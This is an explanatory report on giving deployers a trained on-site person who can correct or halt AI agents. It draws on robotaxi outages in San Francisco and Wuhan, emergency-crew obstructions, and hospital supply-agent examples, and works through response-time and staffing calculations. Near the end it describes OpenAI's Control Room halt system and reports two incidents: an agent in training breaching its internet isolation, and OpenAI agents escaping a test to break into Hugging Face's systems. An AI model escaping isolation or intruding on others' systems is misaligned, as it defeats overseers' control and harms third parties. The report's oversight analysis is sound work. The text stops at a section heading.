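# Keeping a capable human on site who can correct or halt a deployed AI agent

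## What an on-site overseer is and why support has moved away from the site

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and a program carries them out through tools, accounts or machines. It can place an order, edit a record or steer a vehicle, whereas a chatbot only produces text that someone must then act on. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent in its own work, such as a hospital, company, city or utility. Deployers often get their agents from an outside firm, the vendor, which usually continues to maintain them remotely.

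An on-site overseer is someone the deployer has assigned to correct or halt the agent, who is present where the agent's actions take effect and can intervene without the vendor's consent. A hospital whose staff work beside an agent all day still lacks an overseer if the deployer has not given a particular person that job and working controls.

### The parts of an agent

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by the developer of the Claude models, divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to order supplies. The model reads the stock figures and concludes that the wards need more surgical gloves. The harness is the software around the model. It passes the figures in, turns the model's output into an order, and applies rules such as requiring a person to approve spending above a set limit. The tools are the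 services the harness can use, here the stock database and the supplier's ordering site. Without tools, the model could work out that gloves were short but could not buy any. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files and systems it can access there.

These parts run in a loop. The model picks a step, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or a person has to decide something. An early fault can therefore affect many later actions before anyone checks.

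The harness also handles the agent's credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that let it use an account. Credentials limit what an agent can do, and they have little to do with how good the model is. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, point out that a weak model may hold broad credentials, while a model that reasons well may have no power to act. The supplier's site accepts the glove order because the login is valid, whether or not the order is a good one.

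Zhu and Cai write the arrangement as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment and U the person or institution that delegates authority to the agent. They distinguish U from the human operator, who approves, monitors or takes over on the delegator's behalf, and from everyone who bears the consequences without having delegated or operated anything. In the hospital, the purchasing department delegates, a buyer operates, and nurses and patients go without gloves if the agent fails. Separating these roles guards against the common mistake of treating the existence of a takeover button as proof that somebody has effective control.

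Usually no single party controls all the parts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that almost all of them relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. According to the index, when a business builds its agent on a vendor's platform, the vendor cannot foresee every setting in which the agent will run, and the business cannot inspect the underlying model. So the hospital may own the stock database and the supplier account, rent the harness from one firm, and depend through that firm on another firm's model. The hospital's overseer cannot repair the model, but she can cut off or change a part that the hospital controls, such as an account, a connection or a power supply.

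### What counts as on site

An on-site overseer of a machine is someone who can physically reach it. If a delivery robot stops across a ward door, the overseer can walk up to it, press its stop button and push it aside. A technician in another city may know far more about the robot and may even be able to drive it through its camera, but can do nothing once the connection fails.

"On site" here means inside the organisation that the agent's actions affect, with controls that work without the vendor. For software, distance from the hardware matters little. The supply agent may run in a data centre that nobody at the hospital has visited, but it affects the hospital's stock and bank account. A vendor's engineer with a desk in the purchasing office is not an on-site overseer if she needs her head office's permission to stop the agent. A hospital buyer whose only control is a stop button on the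 vendor's web page is not one either, since the page may fail along with the agent. A buyer who can suspend the agent's login at the supplier does qualify, provided that the hospital administers the account and has given her the job.

### Correcting, overriding and halting

Suppose a carton of gloves holds ten boxes, and after the supplier's catalogue changes, the agent orders 40 cartons when the wards need 40 boxes. The buyer can respond in three ways.

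She can correct the agent by changing what it does while it keeps running. For example, she can amend its instructions so that quantities refer to boxes, and the next orders will be correct. She can override it by replacing one of its decisions with her own, such as by cancelling the 40 cartons and ordering 40 boxes. The agent keeps running after an override and may make the same mistake with syringes an hour later. She can also halt the agent so that it takes no further actions.

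Halting the agent does not recall the cartons already on the lorry, and it leaves nobody ordering syringes. The hospital therefore needs a manual fallback, a way for people or simpler tools to do the agent's work while it is off. A safe state is one in which neither the stopped system nor its unfinished work causes further harm. The hospital reaches that state only when someone has dealt with the surplus and resumed ordering what the wards lack.

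Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities in AI safety. They call an agent interruptible if human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse its actions at any point, and if the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. Under their guidance, the agent's developer builds the stop mechanism outside the model's own reasoning, the deployer decides how serious an anomaly must be before someone steps in, and whoever controls the environment undoes the effects of the agent's actions. For the gloves, that would probably be the hospital, because the order is in its account.

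Not every product offers all of these options. In five of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, users could not easily step in or steer once a task had begun. A buyer of such an agent can catch a mistake only before the task starts or after it ends.

### Why vendors support agents from a distance

Support is centralised for good reasons, most obviously because few people understand these systems well. When OpenAI (2026) announced a separate company to help businesses use its models, it expected the company to start with about 150 deployment engineers and specialists. By OpenAI's count, more than one million businesses had adopted its products, which works out to about one specialist for every 6,700 customers. This ratio is crude, because many of those businesses will never need such help and OpenAI's consulting partners supply some of it, but no plausible adjustment would yield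 enough vendor experts to place one at every site.

A central team also lets each expert cover many systems. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, is the clearest documented case. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. The fleet completes more than 400,000 rides a week, which is about 34 rides for every hour that one assistant works. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), about half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in the Philippines.

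The ratio is possible because these assistants answer requests from the cars rather than watching them. When the driving software needs information, it sends a request, and it can use or reject the assistant's answer. If a fault triggers no request, no assistant steps in. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), an investigation of seven driverless-vehicle companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven relied on remote staff and that none would disclose how often those staff stepped in. What remote staff can do also varies by company. Tesla told the senator that its staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, while Waymo's can only advise.

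Hospital delivery robots are an example of closer remote monitoring. Aethon, a Pittsburgh manufacturer, makes robots that carry linen, waste and supplies along hospital corridors. Its web page *It’s more than a delivery robot* describes a command center that monitors customers' robots around the clock and steps in when necessary. The page promotes the service with the line "We are mobile robot experts so you don’t need to be". In Yardi's undated blog post *Medical Robots*, an Aethon representative says that the center resolves over 97 percent of the robots' alerts without any on-site involvement by the customer.

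If that figure is right, remote support handles routine trouble very well, and a hospital would be unwise to give it up. But the figure comes from the vendor and covers only alerts, so it leaves out robots that go wrong without raising one. An older account in VUMC News describes how Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee handled such cases. Staff who noticed a lost or disabled robot could phone the vendor's service desk, where a technician could look through the robot's camera and control it remotely.

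A central team also sees the whole fleet, so it can notice faults that are invisible at any one site. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, notes that warning signs may drift over time or emerge only in aggregate. If a software fault sends too many gloves to forty hospitals, each hospital sees only an odd delivery, and only the vendor is placed to notice the pattern.

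The vendor can then repair the fault everywhere with one update. Updates come often, partly because the models keep changing. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that a harness encodes assumptions about what its model cannot do, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. A local technician who learned the system months ago may not know how it works now. But a bad update can reach every site as quickly as a good one, and Staufer and colleagues warn that shared reliance on a few models creates single points of failure through outages, price changes and lapses in safety.

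Some vendors have recently begun sending staff back to customers' sites. OpenAI's deployment engineers work inside the client's organisation, where OpenAI says they design, build, test and deploy systems. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) put their number in the hundreds as of July 2026, including those gained through the purchase. A good engineer could teach the deployer's staff a great deal, but the engineer works for the vendor, so this does not by itself create an on-site overseer. Froedtert Hospital in Milwaukee comes closer, because a member of its own cleaning and linen team monitors its five Aethon robots from a workstation or tablet, according to Health Facilities Management. That person counts as an overseer rather than an observer only if they can also halt a robot.

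### What an overseer needs in order to succeed

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Monitoring fails if the relevant signs never reach the overseer, or if she misses or misreads them. Intervention depends on her situation awareness, skill, authority and willingness, and on coordination with anyone who shares the job. It must also be feasible in the circumstances, which includes being quick enough.

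Oversight fails if any one of these conditions is missing, as the glove order shows. A buyer who does not know that the catalogue has changed has no reason to intervene. If she notices the oversized order but does not understand the agent's settings, she may make the mistake worse when she tries to correct it. If she understands the fault but her login only lets her view orders, she cannot cancel it. Even with the right login, she may let the order through if she expects to be blamed for a stoppage but not for a surplus. And a willing, skilled and authorised buyer still achieves nothing if her cancellation takes effect after the lorry has left.

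People can easily overlook coordination because a second overseer looks like added safety. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they wrote down who did what and found two designated overseers, each of whom might leave a problem to the other. They also applied it to air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These exercises indicate that the framework helps people find gaps in a plan, but they did not measure whether sites that meet the conditions suffer less harm. The list of conditions is therefore best read as a well-founded account of how oversight fails.

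Whether an overseer can stop an agent depends heavily on the product. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of their 30 agents. Four others acted autonomously with no documented stop option. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. These findings come from public documents up to the end of 2025, so undocumented controls may exist, but an overseer can't use a control they don't know about. Overseers are also less willing to use a control that stops everything. The buyer will hesitate to stop an order for a few hundred spare boxes of gloves if the same switch turns off the agent that books patient transport.

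Centralised support tends to split these conditions between different people. The vendor's staff have the skill and often the controls, but they know only what the site's sensors and software report. People at the site can see the blocked door or the overfull stockroom, but may have neither the training nor the permission to act. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, which creates an illusion of control. A hospital puts a buyer in that position if it names her as overseer and gives her only a telephone number to call.

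## What happened when driverless cars depended on remote help

Driverless taxis have left an unusually full public record of what happens when the people who can correct a system are somewhere else, because police, fire and transit agencies log incidents that obstruct their work. Waymo in the United States and Baidu in China run their own cars, so each company is both vendor and deployer. The people on site are passengers, police officers and firefighters, who have had to deal with stopped cars even though overseeing them was not their job.

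### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reported, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the car first sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so the cars could usually manage the junctions, but the company ran short of people to answer the requests.

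Waymo at first withheld its figures from the California Public Utilities Commission as trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it released some of them in a filing, which reported 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm (Waymo, 2026). The first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars coped for several hours. At about 5 pm the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions without working signals. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

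The filing counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car needed outside help to proceed. With 829 cars in the area, that averages nearly two stops per car, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) described the total as more than 1,500 confused cars. After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo says the total includes some stops with ordinary causes, such as congestion. The length of the stops is still unknown. At a city hearing in March 2026, company representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

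*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, describes three emergencies involving Waymo cars. Firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to let more units in. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm encountered a disabled Waymo car on its way. Staff called Waymo's emergency services hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At a fire near Grant Avenue, a Waymo car blocked the street. A dispatcher trying to reach the company was still on hold at 5:53, 21 minutes after the city had first warned operators to keep their cars away.

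Fire crews who meet a stopped car first try hand signals. If these fail, they speak to the company through the car's exterior speaker and microphone, and the company tries to move the car remotely. If that fails, the company may release the controls so that a firefighter can drive. Firefighters at the car therefore still depended on the company, whose lines were full. City dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between about 3 and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold, with one call lasting 53 minutes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road. SFMTA describes a similar episode in June 2025, when five hotline calls achieved nothing until the mayor sent a text.

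Suspending rides did not clear the streets. SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday, and the largest number came between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. In this report's terms, Waymo had halted its service without reaching a safe state, because someone still had to answer the waiting cars' requests for help or retrieve the cars. Waymo told KQED that its own roadside crews or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times and that first responders had moved two cars. The city found at least four incidents in which first responders had moved cars, and thinks this is an undercount because emergency crews have more urgent work than reporting such incidents.

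Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure. In his view, the company could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began to have trouble. Waymo's timeline, published later, supports his view that it should have suspended service sooner. About 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, and the ambulance was stuck during that time. But Koopman may understate the software's role, because the demand for help came from a rule that made cars request confirmation. Waymo says it wrote this rule out of caution in its early days and was only now refining it for a larger fleet.

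Other experts suspected at the time that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection. Waymo's account of a backlog fits the evidence better, because most of the stopped cars eventually drove on.

### How one shared cause overloads remote staff

Some invented numbers show how quickly such a backlog can form. Suppose that 300 cars each send one request an hour and that each request takes 30 seconds to answer. The number of staff this keeps busy is:

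cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600

That gives 300 × 1 × 30 ÷ 3,600 = 2.5 people. A company with ten on duty has four times what it needs.

Now the traffic lights fail. Each of the 300 cars requests help every five minutes, and each answer takes 60 seconds because the scene is harder to judge. The cars send 3,600 requests an hour, enough to keep 60 people busy. Ten people can answer only 600 an hour, so the backlog grows by 3,000 requests an hour.

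The backlog grows at that rate only at first, because a car that is waiting for an answer sends no new requests. Suppose each car drives for five minutes between an answer and its next request. The ten staff release ten cars a minute, so the fleet settles at about 50 cars driving and 250 standing still. A typical car stands for 25 minutes for every five it drives. The fleet would get most of the way to that state within ten minutes, so a manager would have very little time to notice the surge and call in more people.

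Ten staff looked like plenty because the first calculation assumed that requests arrive independently. On an ordinary day one car meets roadworks and another meets a badly parked van, and neither event makes the other more likely. When a company expects 300 independent requests an hour, the total typically varies by about 17 either way (the square root of 300), so even 350 would be rare. Requests are not independent during a blackout, because every car in the area faces the same problem at the same time. People stuck behind the stopped cars also call to have them moved, which fills the telephone lines. A company can therefore learn almost nothing about demand during a blackout from its totals for ordinary days.

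The order in which staff answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause spiralling delays, worse than the staff shortage alone would cause. He was speculating about Waymo, but he also points to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If staff answer the car at the back of such a jam first, it still can't move. Smith complains that the industry treats each car as independent when the cars block one another.

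Waymo has since added a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests, and an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. At the March hearing, its representatives apologised and described extra training for hotline staff and a way of ranking problems by urgency. They said the company had improved its staffing for large incidents, but gave no numbers. According to CPUC (2026), Waymo gave the regulator more information in May about its procedures for rider safety during disruptions.

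In the invented fleet, doubling the staff to 20 would still leave about 200 of the 300 cars standing. If better software let each car drive for 30 minutes between questions, the original ten people could just about keep up. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests Waymo was probably right to reduce the questions first. However, marking a blackout helps only with blackouts, and an earthquake or heavy smoke would raise other questions. Nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation with real figures, because Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how long its staff took to answer them.

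City supervisors were also troubled by Waymo's reliance on assistants in the Philippines. Waymo's Chinmay Jain replied that their location "had no implications" for the outage. The backlog suggests he has a point, since the queue would have been just as long with the same assistants in Michigan. Even if they had been in California, the firefighters on Grant Avenue would still have had no way to move the car themselves.

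### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Remote staff in San Francisco had more requests than they could answer, while the cars in Wuhan probably lost contact with their remote staff. Wuhan police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A preliminary investigation found that more than 100 cars had stopped, AP (2026) reported.

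Police blamed a "system malfunction" without elaborating. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, said that when so many cars stop together, the link between the cars and the company's central system is more likely to be the cause than the driving software. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the hundredth day after the failure, states as fact that this link was lost and adds that the loss triggered a "minimal risk" routine, which made each car stop where it was. Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its repairs when service partly resumed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

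Stopping in place can be a sensible default on a quiet side street, but some of these cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police recorded no injuries, but CarExpert's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* links at least three road accidents to the outage. Zhu argues that the cars should have been able to pull over to the roadside, which they would have had to do without remote help.

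One passenger, Lu Guanggu, told Wang that a roughly 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. The app kept showing his trip as active, and customer service did not answer his calls. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car mentioned a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded. He could have opened the door but stayed inside because of the traffic.

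Other riders had different experiences with the same controls. One waited ten minutes for staff who, according to the car's screen, would arrive in five, then pressed the emergency button and reached an agent within seconds. The agent said that staff were coming and let the rider get out, FintecDaily reports. Another pressed the button repeatedly, was cut off each time, and then phoned customer service more than 20 times before getting an answer, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Passing traffic police rescued a third, a woman named Zhou, City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reported. An Apollo Go representative told the news service that they knew of no widespread malfunction and could look into a case only with a vehicle number. A central team is supposed to see the whole fleet, but this representative had not received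 whatever information Baidu's engineers had that night.

People at the scene could open doors, get out and direct traffic, but the accounts do not describe any passenger or officer moving a car. According to CarExpert, the outage lasted around two hours, which matches the longest waits riders reported. Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day and resumed it in three districts about four months later. Meanwhile, the Chinese government froze new permits for driverless vehicles and then began issuing them again.

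### Robotaxis in the way of emergency crews

A single car can also cause trouble without a blackout or lost connection, when an emergency creates street conditions its software can't handle. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six cases in which first responders took control of Waymo cars during emergencies and moved them out of traffic.

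In one of these, in August 2025, a fire near Redwood City, California, disrupted a freeway. The highway patrol was sending traffic back the way it had come, and a Waymo car could not turn around. Remote staff could not get it out either, so one of them called 911 and asked for officers to drive the car away and find transport for its passenger. Machine Herald's *Waymo Robotaxis Force First Responders Into Roadside Assistance Role* (2026), an AI-written summary of the investigation, reports that this took an officer about 30 minutes. The remote worker understood the problem but needed someone at the car to fix it.

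The best-documented case is from Austin, Texas, on 1 March 2026. A Waymo car making a U-turn near a mass shooting stopped sideways across the street in front of an ambulance, which took another route. A police officer scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo, got in after about 30 seconds, and took nearly another minute to switch off the automated driving and move the car into a parking garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Waymo says the episode lasted under three minutes, and police said it had no serious consequences.

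More cars got in the way minutes later. The Austin Chronicle reported city officials' testimony that four or five Waymo cars had stacked up at a nearby junction, on the corridor that firefighters had set up for ambulances. Firefighters and police tried hand signals for several minutes and several changes of the traffic lights. The cars moved only after the crews reached Waymo's remote staff. Officials had expected the company to keep its cars about 1,000 feet from a major emergency, but the zone that night was much smaller. Waymo did not attend the meeting. It said it had already answered the city's questions and given a confidential account of its planned improvements.

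A third case occurred on 28 May 2026, after a gas explosion at an apartment building in Dallas. KERA News verified body-camera video of a deputy constable, Jonathan Banda, trying to move an empty Waymo car sitting sideways in the street (*Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo*, 2026). He shouted at it, then pressed the button for rider support. FOX 35 Orlando's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* quotes the employee who answered as saying the system "seems to be having a minor issue". Banda offered to move the car himself, and the employee eventually unlocked it.

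According to Guessing Headlights' *A Dallas Deputy Constable Had to Physically Drive a Leaderless Waymo*, a motoring site's account of the video, Banda waited over a minute for an answer and another two minutes and eight seconds for control of the car, about three and a half minutes in all. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), an AI-generated summary, attributes part of the delay to a request for his identification. Waymo pointed out that other traffic could still get past, though Banda was trying to make room for fire trucks.

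A company must check who is asking for access, or anyone could get into a car. But it could do most of this before an emergency, for instance by giving police and fire services their own way to unlock its cars. Banda spent nearly all of the three and a half minutes reaching the company and getting its consent. The rescue also depended on the car having a steering wheel, which some newer robotaxis lack.

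In these cases remote staff were slow or unable to help, but the accounts do not show that they gave the car a wrong instruction. The clearest example of a wrong instruction comes from Austin, where a Waymo car stopped in January 2026 for a school bus that was loading children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. No crash followed, but the car had been right to stop and the assistant's answer made it less safe.

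People on the street can also get it wrong, since five other vehicles passed the same bus. And remote staff can respond well. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police came, according to the NTSB.

Waymo has responded to the obstruction cases mainly by training first responders, and by its own count had taught more than 25,000 of them how to deal with its cars by December 2025. Training helps, as the officer in Austin showed by following Waymo's guide, but it also makes police and firefighters part of the company's support system. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's emergency management department, objected that they were becoming "default roadside assistance" (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Waymo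 agreed with the city at the March hearing that it relied too much on first responders, according to SFCTA.

### What carries over to software agents

The overload calculation applies to any agent that stops to ask a person. Suppose forty hospitals use the same supply agent and a supplier changes its catalogue overnight. The next morning, every agent may ask about the change, and the vendor's help desk would then receive questions from all forty agents as well as phone calls from the hospitals. Software agents may be even more likely than cars to need help at the same time for the same reason, because so many run on the same few models.

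Before relying on remote support, a deployer should find out what the agent does by default when it loses its connection to the vendor, and whether that is safe in the middle of a job as well as between jobs. The deployer should also find out whether people on site can take control without calling the vendor. In San Francisco, Austin and Dallas, taking over a car usually began with a call to Waymo. A hospital buyer who has to call the vendor before she can suspend the agent's login would be in the same position as Banda, and might, like the dispatcher, spend 53 minutes on the phone.

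These incidents cannot show how often remote support fails. Reporters and city officials recorded them because something went wrong, and nobody has published a comparable count of problems that remote workers solved. They are also weak evidence of how hard it is to halt an agent, because most of these cars had already stopped and the difficulty was getting them to move. A faulty software agent may instead keep acting, and it can place many wrong orders in the three and a half minutes that Banda waited.

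A stopped car is also easy to notice, and it gets in people's way at once. A stopped purchasing agent may do no harm until the gloves run out, which gives the hospital more time to respond, but the problem may also go unnoticed for longer. Once the company had released the controls, the officer in Austin could take over because he already knew how to drive. A hospital that has left its ordering to an agent for two years may have nobody who still knows how to do it.

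## Deciding whether a site needs a person present

A site needs someone present when a serious harm would become permanent before anyone off site, or any automatic stop, could prevent it. Most of a typical agent's actions will not meet that test, and staffing a post day and night is expensive, so the deployer should consider each possible harm separately.

### Comparing response time with time to harm

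The list of harms should include those that halting the agent could cause, such as hospital wards running short of gloves while the supply agent is off, or a stopped delivery robot blocking a door.

For each harm, the deployer estimates how long after a fault starts the result can still be undone, including any time before someone notices the fault. The short end of the range is the safer estimate. If the supplier's lorry usually leaves four hours after an order but sometimes leaves after two, the buyer has two hours. Other harms build up. An agent that sends one wrong order a minute will have sent 150 after two and a half hours, and the hospital has to decide how many it could put right.

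The deployer then works out how long each possible responder would take:

response time = time to notice + time to reach someone who can act + time to decide + time for the action to take effect

A responder can prevent the harm only if this total is shorter than the time to harm. The table below uses invented figures for the hospital. Remote staff take 4 minutes in all, a technician on call nearby takes 25 minutes, and a person on the ward takes 30 seconds.

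| Harm | Time to harm | Automatic stop | Remote staff | On call nearby | Someone present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A moving robot hits a patient | 1 second | In time | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| A stopped robot blocks a door in an emergency | 2 minutes | No use | Too late | Too late | In time |
| A wrong order leaves the warehouse | 2 hours | In time if a rule catches it | In time | In time | In time |
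| Wards run out of gloves while the agent is off | 2 days | No use | In time if they can place orders | In time | In time |

Only the blocked door needs someone present, and the hospital may not have to create a new post even for that. It could route the robots away from that door or show the ward staff how to push one aside. It could also delay harm elsewhere, for example by asking the supplier to hold every order until late afternoon. If a serious harm would still happen before anyone could respond, the agent should not have the power to cause it.

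Some harms are too small to justify keeping a person on site. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine and lost money over a month, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A weekly check of the accounts could have limited those losses.

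A person standing nearby may also fail to act. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Pressing the button required no skill or permission, but none of the riders was responsible for stopping the escalator. The "someone present" column therefore applies only if the deployer has assigned and trained that person.

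That person also needs a working control. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he retained. In incidents involving agents or physical harm where a stop was possible but didn't happen, the technical means to stop the system were mostly missing. The sample includes only cases in which harm occurred, so it can't show how often a timely stop works, but it suggests that a deployer should check the controls before hiring someone to use them.

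### How fast central control can be

The best published figure for central control comes from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026. OpenAI says it can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The figure applies to OpenAI's internal research jobs, such as training and testing new models, not to a hospital's use of an OpenAI model.

The system behind the figure is called Control Room. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026) explains that a monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to be stopped. When that job next requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permission checks. Researchers do not have to build a stop into each program they write, since the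 refusal happens where the model runs. OpenAI handles its public services separately.

The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the response time. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes a September 2026 incident in which an agent in training found a gap in its isolation from the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Staff stopped the job two and a half hours after the review began. A faster switch would have made little difference, because most of the delay came between the start of the review and the decision to stop.

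Still, few deployers could detect a problem within 15 minutes. OpenAI monitors all output from its most advanced models in research, which takes a great deal of computing. It expected the tighter controls it announced in August to add about 20 percent on average to the computing needed for parts of training, according to Fortune (2026). A vendor can spread such costs over many customers. A central monitor may well catch a software fault that shows up in the agent's output sooner than an employee who checks a screen every half hour.

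### What still works when something else fails

A responder who is fast on an ordinary day may be unable to help during the event that causes the fault. So the deployer should repeat the comparison three times, once assuming the power is out, once assuming the network is down, and once assuming the vendor is unavailable.

Remote staff can't correct or halt an agent without a connection to it. An automatic stop inside a robot still works when the network fails, but one that runs on the vendor's servers may not. A technician on call needs a working phone to hear about the problem and a clear road to the site. Someone on site avoids most of these difficulties, unless their only control is a web page or the door to the equipment room needs power to open.

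The deployer should also ask how many other sites would call for remote help at the same time. During San Francisco's blackout, Waymo's remote staff stayed connected but were overloaded. Smith also raises the possibility that a car may reject everything its remote assistants suggest. In that case, more assistants would not help, and someone would have to take control of the car.

Vendors can also be slow to learn that their system is at fault. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Perez's account, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The case differs from a hospital's because Hugging Face had not deployed the agents. But Hugging Face had people and tools that could act without waiting for an explanation,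 and a deployer needs the same when the vendor doesn't answer.

### What a person on site costs

A week has 168 hours. An employee on a 40-hour contract who is away for eight weeks a year, through holidays, sickness and training, provides an average of about 34 usable hours a week:

40 × 44 ÷ 52 = 33.8

168 ÷ 34 = 4.9

Keeping one post staffed at all times therefore takes about five people. If each person costs the hospital $80,000 a year (an invented figure), the post costs $400,000 a year. Handovers and cover for meal breaks add to this.

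If having a person present saved $10,000 more than the next best arrangement each time the agent went wrong, the agent would have to go wrong 40 times a year for the post to pay for itself. A hospital whose agent failed that often should replace the agent. Where lives are at risk, money is a poor measure, and the hospital should apply the standard it already uses for other safety posts.

Staffing the post costs much less if the agent works fewer hours. A supply agent that runs from 7 am to 7 pm on weekdays needs cover for 60 hours a week, which takes about 1.8 people. Many purchasing and record-keeping agents could keep such hours with little loss, but a delivery robot that carries urgent samples at night could not.

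Sharing a responder also cuts the cost. If six nearby sites share one post, each pays for about 0.8 of a person. If each site makes two one-hour calls a week, a site that calls at a random moment has about a 6 percent chance of having to wait, because the other five occupy the responder for 10 of the week's 168 hours. This estimate fails if all six sites use the same agent and a bad update reaches them together, because five sites would then have to wait while the responder helps one.

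The cheapest way to have someone present is to train people who are already on site. A hospital, for example, has porters, security guards and nurses on duty all night. It might train 15 of them so that every shift has a trained person despite absences. If each receives 16 hours of instruction and 8 hours of drills in the first year, the training takes 360 hours in total, about a fifth of one employee's working year. A dedicated post would need five employees.

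But these staff have other duties, and an emergency that stops a robot may also keep every nurse busy. The arrangement works when halting the robot takes a minute and little judgement. If the overseer has to diagnose a fault or run the manual fallback for hours, the hospital must decide who takes over her usual work.

### The dispute over human operators in trucks and taxis

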